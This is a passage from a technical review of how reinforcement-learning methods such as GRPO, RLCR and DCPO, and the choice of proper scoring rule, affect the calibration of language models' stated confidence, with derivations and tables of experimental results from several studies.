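Without the division, the 90% report gains a little in most cases and loses a lot in the others, so training makes it less likely on average. With the division, every gain or loss counts as 1, so the 90% report has a positive average advantage because the event happens more often than not. If the report is 99% instead of 90%, the average advantage without the division is much worse, at −0.39, but with the division it is still +0.40. The Brier score also gives +0.40 with the division.

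Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove a general version for any number of outcomes. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect on the expected update as keeping the proper score and changing the true probabilities. The new probability of outcome k is proportional to

q(k) / (σ(k) + ε),

where q(k) is its true probability, σ(k) is the standard deviation of the group's scores when k occurs, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, the weights are 0.7/0.126 = 5.57 for the event and 0.3/0.549 = 0.55 against it. The model therefore learns as if the event had a 91% chance.

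This false target also moves as the model learns. When all the reports lie close to one value r, the scores spread out more for the less expected outcome. For any smooth proper score, the spread when the event does not happen is r/(1 − r) times the spread when it does. The odds of the target are then the true odds multiplied by the reported odds. If a model correctly reports 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, its target has odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. Once it reports 84%, the target rises to 93%. The report drifts toward 100% for any event with a true chance above one half, and toward 0% for any event below one half. This error is training-fixable because omitting the division by the spread stops the drift, though switching to another proper score does not.

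With three or more outcomes, the division does not always produce overconfidence. Ye and colleagues show that it sharpens a forecast if the more probable outcomes have the smaller spreads, and that otherwise it can flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. Their proof also assumes that every response in the group uses the same evidence, which is not quite true when models search for their own.

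### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, first tested the effect on a task with known probabilities. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories and gave each category its own random rate of "yes". Their model was a simple table that learned which of 99 probabilities to report for each category, with the log score as its reward. They trained it with GRPO, with GRPO without the division, and with two other common algorithms that do not divide. PPO subtracts a learned prediction of the reward, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group.

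They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on the results of real gene-editing experiments. The model had to predict how likely disturbing one gene was to strongly affect a given trait of the cell. They tested it on genes that were not disturbed in the training data.

| Algorithm | Synthetic: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Genes: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
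| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the synthetic task, the model trained with GRPO reported the highest available probability for every category with a rate above 50% and the lowest for every category with a rate below it. The size of the error fits this behaviour. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those above 50% average 75%, so reporting 99% for all of them is 24 points too high on average. Accuracy hardly changes because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a developer tracking only accuracy would miss the error.

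The lower AUROC is harder to repair afterwards. Recalibration could remove the calibration error by turning every 99% into 75%, but the model would still not distinguish a category with a 55% rate from one with a 95% rate. Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out another possible cause, the clipping that limits how far one update can move the model. When they changed the clipping threshold and the number of updates per batch on the synthetic task, the results were nearly identical.

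Ye and colleagues ran the same comparison on a much larger system, the 106-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air. They trained it to search news articles and forecast events taken from the betting site Polymarket. They did two pairs of runs, one pair with the Brier score as the reward and the other with the log score. The runs within each pair differed only in the division. The Brier scores below use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2.

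| Reward | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

On the same benchmark, the model scored 0.731 before forecasting training, and a forecaster that spread its probability evenly over the outcomes scored 0.771. Training with the division therefore made the forecasts worse than no training. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.099 and 0.114). Under Murphy's decomposition, most of the loss was in reliability and little was in resolution.

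Unusable forecasts explain part of the gap in the first row, possibly about half. They received the worst possible score, and there were 121 of them among 3,188 forecasts with the division, against 3 without it. The second pair had 10 unusable forecasts against 13, and its gap is just as large. Both gaps also remained significant when Ye and colleagues counted only forecasts that were usable in both runs. Their tests cover variation between questions but not between training runs. However, the same gap appeared under two rewards, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

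Dividing by the standard deviation should do the most damage in forecasting, where one outcome decides every score in a group. On a mathematics problem, a group usually contains both right and wrong answers, and their rewards are divided by the same standard deviation, so a confident error keeps its penalty relative to a correct answer. Only groups whose answers are all right or all wrong behave like forecasting groups. This may be why some methods that keep the division still improve calibration in mathematics.

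### Supervised training on the same score

Without the division, RL differs from ordinary supervised training only in that it estimates the effect of a reward from sampled responses, whereas supervised training computes the score directly from the model's probabilities. For a model that chooses among fixed options, the two agree on average under a suitable choice of reward.

Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, give the derivation. Let p(a) be the probability the model gives to option a, and let c(a) be 1 if a is correct and 0 otherwise. The model samples an option and receives the reward c(a) − p(a), "correct minus stated probability". The basic RL update moves the parameters by the reward times ∇log p(a), where ∇ stands for the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. Averaged over the options the model might sample, the update is

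Σ p(a) [c(a) − p(a)] ∇log p(a) = Σ [c(a) − p(a)] ∇p(a) = −½ ∇ Σ [p(a) − c(a)]².

The first step holds because p(a)∇log p(a) equals ∇p(a), and the second is the derivative of a square. The last sum is the Brier score in its original form, so the average RL update with this reward is half the negative gradient of the Brier score. Without the −p(a) term, the reward is the accuracy reward and the average update is Σ c(a)∇p(a), which raises the probability of the correct option and has no term to stop the increase at the right level.

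*SanSi* compared two versions of the model. One trained throughout on a supervised loss. The other used that loss for the first 200 of 1,000 steps and then switched to RL with this reward, sampling 32 answers per question and not dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy barely differed, and the ECE was slightly lower with RL, at 0.076 against 0.093.

The RL version was slightly worse at detecting missing evidence. The AUROC of the model's confidence for distinguishing questions that included the key evidence from those that did not was 0.935 after supervised training and 0.919 after RL. The model gave a firm answer to 17.5% of the unanswerable questions after supervised training and 21.6% after RL, although the RL figure had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three runs. The two versions were also trained on slightly different scores, because the supervised loss added a log score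 to the Brier score. Training on the log score alone raised the ECE to 0.104, so the choice of score mattered about as much as the choice between RL and supervised training. These results give no evidence that sampling by itself makes a model overconfident.

Supervised training can also reach confidence written in words. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, let a model answer a question and then look at the probability it gives to writing each confidence from 0% to 100%. If q(i) is the probability of writing i%, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, their loss is

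Σ q(i) (y − i/100)².

If the model is equally likely to write "60%" or "90%" after a wrong answer, the supervised loss is 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.585. RL with the Brier score would instead sample one of the two confidences and apply a penalty of 0.36 or 0.81. The average update over many samples is the same, but the supervised version has no sampling noise. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model always writes the percentage closest to its true chance of being correct.

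They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others.

| Model | HotpotQA ECE, before | After | Average ECE on five datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.277 | 0.108 |
| Ministral | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.439 | 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.378 | 0.287 |

The method beat two earlier forms of confidence training, whose best HotpotQA result on Llama was 0.295. Li and colleagues did not compare it with RL on the same score, so we can't tell from the table which is better. On Qwen, however, the same proper score and an exact update left an ECE of 0.42 even on the training dataset, so a large error can survive without a flawed reward or GRPO's division.

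Supervised training also has limits. ConfTuner's loss can sum over every possible confidence value because there are only 101, but there are far too many possible chains of reasoning to sum over, so training the reasoning itself on the outcome still requires sampling. Antunes and colleagues give another case where RL is the right method, in which an office routes court letters to its departments. After sending a letter, the office learns whether it chose the right department, but if it chose wrongly, it doesn't learn which department was right.

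A widely reported contrast between supervised training and reinforcement learning also changes the score used for training. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared supervised training on the log score with GRPO on the accuracy reward. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, Qwen3-1.7B reached 68.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.074 with supervised training, against 73.7% and 0.244 with GRPO. Only the GRPO model reasoned before answering, and confidence was measured as the probability of the answer token rather than a stated confidence. When they sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models, at least 94% of the responses had an answer probability above 0.99.

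They conclude that RL has no calibrated responses to reinforce. That is true of these models, but the accuracy reward would not have favoured calibrated responses even if the models had produced them. Changing the training to adjust the answer probabilities directly reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 9 points while accuracy held steady.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

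In Damani and colleagues' experiments, RLCR's combined reward lowered accuracy by less than one point. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that such rewards face a basic conflict. They prove that for an overconfident model, the update that raises accuracy fastest and the one that improves calibration fastest point in opposing directions.

Their proof treats a model's confidence on a question as the average of the confidence values of all possible responses, and assumes that more confident responses are more often right. Lowering that average then means making confident responses rarer, which removes more right answers than wrong ones.

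This result is narrower than it sounds, because a model that writes its confidence as a number can lower that number without changing its answer. The proof also holds accuracy fixed when working out how to reduce calibration error, but that error depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy, so raising accuracy can reduce it too. Suppose half of a model's responses are right, with an average confidence of 90% in the right ones and 70% in the wrong ones. Its confidence averages 80%, 30 points above its accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 60% and changes nothing else, average confidence rises only to 82%, and the gap shrinks to 22 points. A conflict between the accuracy and calibration updates at one moment in training also wouldn't mean that the best accuracy and the best calibration are incompatible, since RLCR's expected reward is highest when a model has both.

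Even so, Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO, worked well. The model writes its reasoning and answer first, then a marker, then its confidence. The accuracy reward affects only the text before the marker, and a separate confidence reward affects only the text after it. GRPO computes an advantage for each part and still divides each by its own standard deviation.

They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and averaged the results over five benchmarks. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, and RLCR reached 56.5% with an ECE of 0.139. When they kept DCPO's other components but stopped separating the two parts, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258. This comparison is their best evidence that the two goals interfere with each other during training, whatever the reason.

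How much accuracy RLCR loses depends on the baseline. The model trained with the accuracy reward scored 60.4% when the researchers read its confidence from token probabilities, but 57.4% when it had to write its confidence out. The second baseline is fairer because the RLCR model also has to write out its confidence. Against that baseline, RLCR scored 0.9 points lower on average, the same drop Damani and colleagues found on HotpotQA.

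| Benchmark | Accuracy reward | RLCR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 90.2% | +2.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0% | 75.0% | +3.0 |
| AMC 2024 | 58.9% | 60.5% | +1.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 24.1% | −4.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% | −7.2 |

RLCR did better than the accuracy reward on the three benchmarks where the model is right more than half the time and worse on the other two. The pattern was similar in programming, where RLCR lost more accuracy on the harder benchmark. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5, which is hard, was 32.0% with the accuracy reward and 26.7% with RLCR, while the loss on the easy HumanEval+ was 1.3 points. The AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so their differences amount to one or two problems.

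The reward could explain both groups' findings. At a stated confidence q, RLCR's reward is 2q higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one. This difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.4 at 20%, which is less than the 0.6 a model gains by lowering its confidence in a wrong answer from 80% to 20%. On hard questions, the stated confidence can therefore affect the reward more than whether the answer is right. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the whole response, so it may reinforce poor reasoning that ended with a suitably low confidence and discourage good reasoning that ended with a badly chosen one.

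With enough training these effects should average out, since neither changes the best policy. In a short run on hard problems they could lower scores by several points, and Ma and colleagues trained for only about 120 steps. Damani and colleagues tested mainly on questions that their model answered correctly more than half the time, where the reward for being right is stronger. Separating the two parts avoids the problem, because the reasoning then receives the plain accuracy reward at full strength. Nobody has tested this account directly by training on easy and hard questions separately, with and without the separation.

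DCPO's confidence reward is not proper, so a better score cannot explain its success. The reward penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the whole group's accuracy with the response's own correctness. Suppose the two have equal weight, 70% of the group is right, and the model cannot tell which of its answers are right. The target is then 85% for a right answer and 35% for a wrong one. The model minimises its expected penalty by reporting 85%, although the true chance is 70%. A version that used only the response's own correctness as the target, which favours claiming certainty, still had an ECE of 0.138, about the same as RLCR with its proper score.

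## Errors left when training stops short of the optimum

A proper scoring rule identifies the best of all possible predictors. Training searches only among the predictors that one model can express, and it stops after a limited number of steps. A model can therefore achieve the best score it can under these limits and still be miscalibrated, even when the learning algorithm has worked as intended.

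### A best fit that is miscalibrated

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities. Each case has a measurement x. Half of the cases are negative, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability that a case is positive is therefore 0% when x is below −1, 50% when x is between −1 and 1, and 100% when x is above 1.

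Logistic regression with one measurement can only produce probabilities of the form 1/(1 + e^−(ax + b)), which follow an S-shaped curve. In this example, the log score is best at b = 0 and a slope a of about 1.45. The fitted curve rises from 19% at x = −1 to 81% at x = 1. Cases given 75% are positive half the time, and cases given 85% are positive every time. More data would not help, because no choice of a and b turns the curve into a step.

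Logistic regression can also forecast 50% for every case, by setting a to zero, and that forecast would be perfectly calibrated. But its average loss (the log score with the sign reversed) is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the fitted curve and 0.35 for the true probabilities. Minimising a proper loss here therefore produces a miscalibrated predictor that separates the cases better than the calibrated one.

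### Recalibration and the post-processing gap

Recalibration, which adjusts a model's predictions after training, can easily correct the fitted curve. Replacing every prediction between 19% and 81% with 50%, every higher one with 100% and every lower one with 0% gives the true probability in every case. Recalibration methods differ in the kind of function that developers fit to held-out cases. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped function of the model's raw score, and isotonic regression uses a step function that never decreases. In this example, isotonic regression would find the right correction, given enough data. Platt scaling would change nothing, because logistic regression already fits the best S-shaped curve. Recalibration helps only if its function can make a correction that the trained model could not.

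Błasiok and colleagues turn the possible gain from recalibration into a measure of how far a model is from being calibrated. If f is the prediction and y the outcome, 0 or 1, the post-processing gap is

E[(y − f)²] − min E[(y − κ(f))²],

where E stands for the average over all cases. The minimum is over functions κ whose correction, κ(v) − v, changes no faster than the prediction v itself. Predictions that are nearly equal therefore receive nearly equal corrections, which keeps the corrections simple.

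They compare this gap with the smooth calibration error, which is the largest average of (y − f) × η(f) over all functions η that stay between −1 and 1 and change no faster than the prediction. If outcomes are above the predictions in one part of the range and below them in another, some η matches that pattern and makes the average positive. The smooth calibration error is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model.

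ECE is less suited to a theorem because a tiny change in predictions can change it sharply. Suppose a model gives 49.9% to an event that never happens and 50.1% to one that always does. With a separate bin for each prediction, its ECE is almost 0.5, yet moving both predictions to 50% makes the model perfectly calibrated. The original model's smooth calibration error is only about 0.0005.

The main theorem bounds the gap on both sides:

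(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

The proof expands a square. Adding a correction η to the prediction changes the expected squared loss by

−2E[(y − f)η] + E[η²].

The last term is never negative, so no correction can lower the loss by more than twice the smooth calibration error. For the lower bound, let β be the average of (y − f)η for the best η. The smaller correction βη lowers the loss by 2β² − β²E[η²], which is at least β² because η is never larger than 1. A 60% forecast for a fair coin meets this bound exactly, with a smooth calibration error of 0.1 and a gap of 0.01. A similar theorem holds for the log score if the correction applies to the log odds instead of the probability.

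A model can be calibrated even when it is far from the best possible predictor, as long as no simple correction of its output would lower the loss. A simple correction would always lower the loss of a badly miscalibrated model.

Large neural networks may meet this condition without special effort. One or two extra layers can compute a simple correction. If that correction would lower the loss, the developer would probably have added the layers already, or the training algorithm would have found the correction using the existing layers. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised procedure that minimises the squared loss plus λ times a measure of the network's complexity. If a simple correction adds at most 1 to the complexity, the post-processing gap is at most λ and the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. They acknowledge that they have plausible reasons, but no proof,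 that a similar result holds for real networks.

The gap also has to be small on new data. An earlier generation of image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, which left no gap on the training examples but a large one on new images, and the classifiers were overconfident. Modern language models are less prone to this problem because many of them see most of their training text only once.

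### Calibration from pretraining

Pretraining minimises log loss on the next piece of text, so by this argument pretrained models should be calibrated about that text, and experiments generally show that they are. It is less obvious that they should be calibrated about the meaning of an answer. A model asked for the capital of France can write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a longer sentence, and nothing in pretraining adds up the probabilities of these wordings.

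Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration over meanings by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping those that mean the same thing. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is correct. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. If the model is calibrated, it should be right on about 70% of the questions where it has that confidence.

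Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation extends the post-processing argument. Suppose that, on some set of questions, a pretrained model gives its most likely answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right for only 60% of the questions. The model could lower its loss by making every wording of that answer slightly less likely. To do this, it must adjust the probabilities for the first word, which requires predicting how likely it is to end up with that answer before writing any of it. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such improvement is left. Only experiments and weaker theorems support the claims that pretraining finds improvements that are easy to learn, and that this one is easy for a model that can predict its own answers.

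The explanation predicts that pretrained models will be calibrated when they answer directly. The prediction doesn't extend to models trained further with RL, because their reward is usually not a proper scoring rule. It also doesn't extend to models that reason at length before answering, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation when it writes the first word.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models from about 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Size made no visible difference to calibration, even for models with under a billion parameters. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its answers also disagree more from sample to sample.

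Models with further training were often overconfident. In one Mistral family, the same pretrained model exists in a version with supervised training alone and in a version with an additional stage that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The pretrained and supervised versions, which both minimise a proper loss, were better calibrated than the version trained on preferences. This is only one family, but the result fits the wider pattern. As with the accuracy reward, such overconfidence does not necessarily mean that the model's own estimate of being correct is wrong.

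Reasoning before answering also miscalibrated pretrained models on mathematics, but it made them underconfident. On school-level word problems, the most common answer was almost always right, though it often accounted for well under 100% of the samples. If 60% of the samples agree and such answers are right 98% of the time, the model is underconfident by 38 percentage points. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered without reasoning first, so the mathematics was not the cause.

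In the most direct test of the explanation, which needed no correct answers, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to pretrained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes to predict each model's own distribution of final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model tended to be well calibrated. The evidence comes from one model series and one dataset, and whether a distribution is "easy to learn" depends on the add-on. Still, the test could have contradicted the explanation, which is that an error can remain under a proper loss because the model lacks a quantity it would need to correct the error.

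### Errors hidden within groups

A model can have a post-processing gap of zero and still make large errors. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in one group and 50% in another, and the groups are the same size. If the model cannot tell the groups apart, its best option is to state 70% confidence every time. This makes it perfectly calibrated overall, but its stated confidence is 20 points too low in the first group and 20 points too high in the second.

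The model's Brier score is 0.21, and correctly stating 90% for one group of questions and 50% for the other would lower it to 0.17. Recalibration can't close this gap because it can't raise resolution. Training can fix this error if the questions contain the information needed to tell the groups apart; otherwise, the error is irreducible.

Multicalibration means calibration within many groups at once. Błasiok and colleagues proved in another paper that minimising squared loss over sufficiently deep networks gives multicalibration for groups that a smaller network could identify. As before, if a small network could identify a group with a consistent error, adding that network to the large one would lower the loss. The result holds at the minimum, but a training run may end well before reaching it.

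Tan and colleagues report a real case in the small Qwen2.5 model trained on BigMath with RLCR's reward. They sorted the questions into thirds by how often another model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved them.

| BigMath questions | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.3% | 86.1% | −9.2 |
| Medium | 74.8% | 71.6% | −3.2 |
| Hard | 31.2% | 50.5% | +19.3 |
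| All | 66.8% | 69.2% | +2.4 |

The overall ECE is 0.024, which would pass most tests of calibration. But for a user who asks mainly hard questions, the model would be overconfident by 19 points. Its confidence falls as questions get harder, but much more slowly than its accuracy.

Part of this pattern would appear even in a model that made the best use of the question text. The difficulty labels come from another model's success rate, which can be only partly predicted from the text. Anyone who sorts questions by information a forecaster lacks will find its forecasts too low on the easy questions and too high on the hard ones.

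The HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs make a cleaner test because the prompt shows what makes a question hard. With both relevant paragraphs in the prompt, the model's confidence averaged 62.9% and its accuracy was 63.2%. With neither, its confidence averaged 34.4% and its accuracy was 20.3%. The prompt contained the information needed to correct this overconfidence, so further training could plausibly remove it.

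### Five proper rules with the same training budget

All proper scoring rules have the same optimum, but they differ in how much it costs to miss it. In the formulas for safe rewards given earlier, the expected reward changes at the rate h(c)(c − p) as the stated confidence c moves away from the true probability p. Writing w(c) for −h(c), the expected cost of stating q when the truth is p is

∫ |t − p| w(t) dt, taken over the range between p and q.

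The weight w sets how much an error matters at each probability t. For the Brier score, w is 2 everywhere, and the penalty is (q − p)². For the log score, w is 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches 0% or 100%.

Turtel and colleagues used these differences in their experiment on forecasting news events with GPT-OSS-120B. They trained with the Brier, log and spherical scores. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²). They also used two rules from the beta family, in which w is proportional to t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1). Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) concentrates it around 50%. Under Beta(8,8), stating 60% for an event with a true chance of 50% raises the expected penalty about 40 times as much as stating 20% for one with a true chance of 10%. Under the Brier score, the two errors raise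 the expected penalty equally.

The training set had 7,076 questions from news between July 2024 and January 2026. Training ran for 200 steps with a batch size of 32, so the model saw at most 6,400 questions, none of them twice. Turtel and colleagues then sampled five forecasts for each of 965 held-out questions. The penalty columns below apply each rule's formula to the same two errors.

| Training rule | Cost of 20% for a 10% event | Cost of 60% for a 50% event | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Average tokens |
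|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.017 | 0.0006 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0003 | 0.014 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

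Training with each scoring rule improved the Brier score. The improvement was statistically significant at the 1% level for every rule except Beta(8,8), for which it was significant at the 5% level. Beta(8,8) also left the ECE almost unchanged, probably because it gives little weight to low forecasts. Most of the held-out questions resolved to no, so many forecasts should be low, and in that range Beta(8,8) hardly distinguishes a good forecast from a mediocre one. Replacing it with the log score cut the ECE by more than half. By the definitions used here, the error removed by this change is reward-fixable, even though Beta(8,8) is a proper scoring rule.

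The differences among the other rules are much less certain, because the main comparison used one training run per rule. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each, and the order of their Brier scores reversed. The average was 0.1651 after training on the log score and 0.1662 after training on the Brier score. The AUROC averaged 0.7395 for both. The log rule still had a lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066), though one of its runs was worse calibrated than the best Brier run.

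Two of the log runs had ECEs of 0.034 and 0.031. With 965 questions and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an ECE of about 0.03 by chance. Those runs therefore have little measurable miscalibration left, and most of their remaining Brier score must come from events that the news did not settle or from evidence that the model failed to use.

### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues used the bias-information-noise model to find out what each rule had improved. Two of them, Satopää and Tetlock, had introduced the model with colleagues in 2021. It treats each forecast as the result of a hidden, normally distributed signal. Bias is a shift of the whole signal up or down. Information is the part of the signal's variation that correlates with the outcome, and noise is the part that doesn't. A forecaster swayed by irrelevant details in an article is noisy in this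 sense, even if the same article always produces the same forecast.

The table shows each component's contribution to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means the component got worse.

| Training rule | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
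| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 8.1 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 5.8 |

Reduced bias accounts for more than half of the gain under every rule. The trained models gave low probabilities far more often than the untrained one, which suits a set of questions where most events do not happen. Recalibrating the untrained model might have removed much of this bias with far less computation, but Turtel and colleagues did not include that comparison. Recalibration could not have produced the gain in information.

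The log and Brier rules reached almost the same total in different ways. Training on the log score made the forecasts steadier, and training on the Brier score made them follow the evidence more closely. This contrast held across the three seeds. Relative to the log rule, the Brier rule gained 2.5 points in information but lost 2.3 to noise and 1.2 to bias. The estimates for the other rules are less reliable. The spherical rule's noise contribution, for example, was +1.1 with one forecast per question and −1.5 with the median of five.

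Taking the median of several forecasts also reduces noise. For the untrained model, taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier score from 0.1861 to 0.1788, about a third of the way to the best trained result. Taking the median also improved the Brier-trained model more than the log-trained one, as expected if the log-trained model had less noise to remove.

These results come from one base model and one set of news questions. Turtel and colleagues used the same learning rate and other settings for all the rules, so a rule that did poorly might do better with its own settings. The amount of computation also differed between the rules. The experiment shows that proper rules can lead to different forecasters after a short run, but it is too small to establish which rule produces which kind of error in general.

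### Rules that lean toward over- or underconfidence

Tan and colleagues designed rewards to lean toward either overconfidence or underconfidence. All are proper and give no incentive for deliberate failure. In their "Overconfidence-k" rewards, the weight w(c) is proportional to 1/(1/k + c), so errors matter most at low confidence. In the "Underconfidence-k" rewards, it is proportional to 1/(1/k + 1 − c), so errors matter most at high confidence. A larger k makes the weight more uneven. RLCR's reward has a constant weight and lies between the two families. A hybrid of the Brier and log scores is at the underconfident end, and it gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

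For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence instead of 70% reduces the hybrid's expected reward by 0.130, while stating 50% reduces it by 0.047. Under RLCR's reward, either error reduces it by 0.040. A model that is unsure of its chance of being right still does best to state its average estimate, because the expected reward for any stated confidence is linear in that chance. Tan and colleagues' suggestion that such uncertainty will make the model lean toward the side with the smaller loss is therefore not quite correct. The difference in losses can matter when a model's reports scatter around their target, or when training stops while its confidence is still changing.

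The table shows how far average confidence exceeded accuracy after training, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean underconfidence.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | The same, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 70 | 76 | 46 | 53 | 43 |
| Accuracy only | 32 | 57 | 33 | 55 | 38 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 18 | 8 | 33 | 23 | 33 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 21 |
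| Overconfidence-1 | 2 | −3 | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| RLCR | 2 | −1 | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −4 | −4 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1 | −3 | 11 | 5 | 18 |

Overconfidence tends to shrink from the top of the table to the bottom, as Tan and colleagues intended. But most of the change happens in the upper rows, and the strength of the penalty explains it at least as well as its direction does. Under Overconfidence-1000, the penalty for stating 90% when the truth is 70% is only 0.004, a tenth of the penalty under RLCR's reward. All the models started heavily overconfident, so a weak penalty would leave them overconfident after a fixed number of steps even if it were symmetric. From Overconfidence-4 downward, the order is irregular, and the results for the asymmetric rewards do not clearly differ from RLCR's.

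Qwen3-4B stayed overconfident by at least 14 points under every reward, and was slightly more overconfident with the hybrid reward than with RLCR's. It trained for 200 steps, compared with 500 for the smaller Qwen2.5 model in the other columns, so longer training might have reduced its overconfidence further. Recalibration could immediately remove the average overconfidence, but not the differences between groups of prompts. With RLCR's reward, Qwen3-4B was overconfident by 12 points when both relevant paragraphs were in the prompt and by 19 points when neither was.

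## Correct answers never sampled and reasoning never scored

Longer training can correct an error only if the model sometimes samples something better. RL makes sampled responses more or less likely, so it cannot reinforce an answer the model never samples. The accuracy reward also depends only on the final answer, so bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer earns full reward.

### Groups in which every answer is wrong

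Suppose a model answers a question eight times under the accuracy reward and is wrong every time. Every reward is 0, so the group's average and every advantage are also 0, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight answers are right, because each advantage is then 1 − 1 = 0.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use the term "zero-advantage groups" for groups of responses that all receive the same reward, as when every response is wrong. If a correct answer has probability p per sample, a group of G responses misses it with probability (1 − p)^G. An answer with a 1 in 10,000 chance per sample appears in about 0.08% of groups of eight (1 − 0.9999⁸). If training returns to the question 20 times, the chance of sampling the answer at least once is 1.6%. If it did appear once in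 a group, its advantage would be 7/8, against −1/8 for each wrong answer, and training would reinforce it strongly.

When all eight sampled answers are wrong, changing the reward doesn't easily help. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 changes nothing if the algorithm subtracts the group's average. RLCR's reward, which includes the Brier score, distinguishes between the wrong answers if their stated confidences differ, but it gives the highest reward to the one with the lowest confidence. An algorithm that doesn't subtract the average can use the −1 score to make all eight wrong answers less likely, and some of the probability it removes may go to the right one. For example, if training eliminates a wrong answer that had a 50% probability and the other answers keep their proportions, the right answer's probability could rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000.

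Groups without a signal can be very common. In one Python task in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), only 1.5% of updates carried any signal from newly sampled answers. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems for which it sampled no right answer, though a weaker model would fail more groups anyway.

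Developers can discard such groups and sample other questions instead, as the widely used training method DAPO does, according to *EP-GRPO* (2026). This saves computation, but the model still learns nothing from the questions it failed. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, in which the model is given part of a reference solution and has to finish it. The method adjusts how much of the solution it provides until some of the model's attempts succeed and others fail.

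### Pass@k and the claim that RL adds no new abilities

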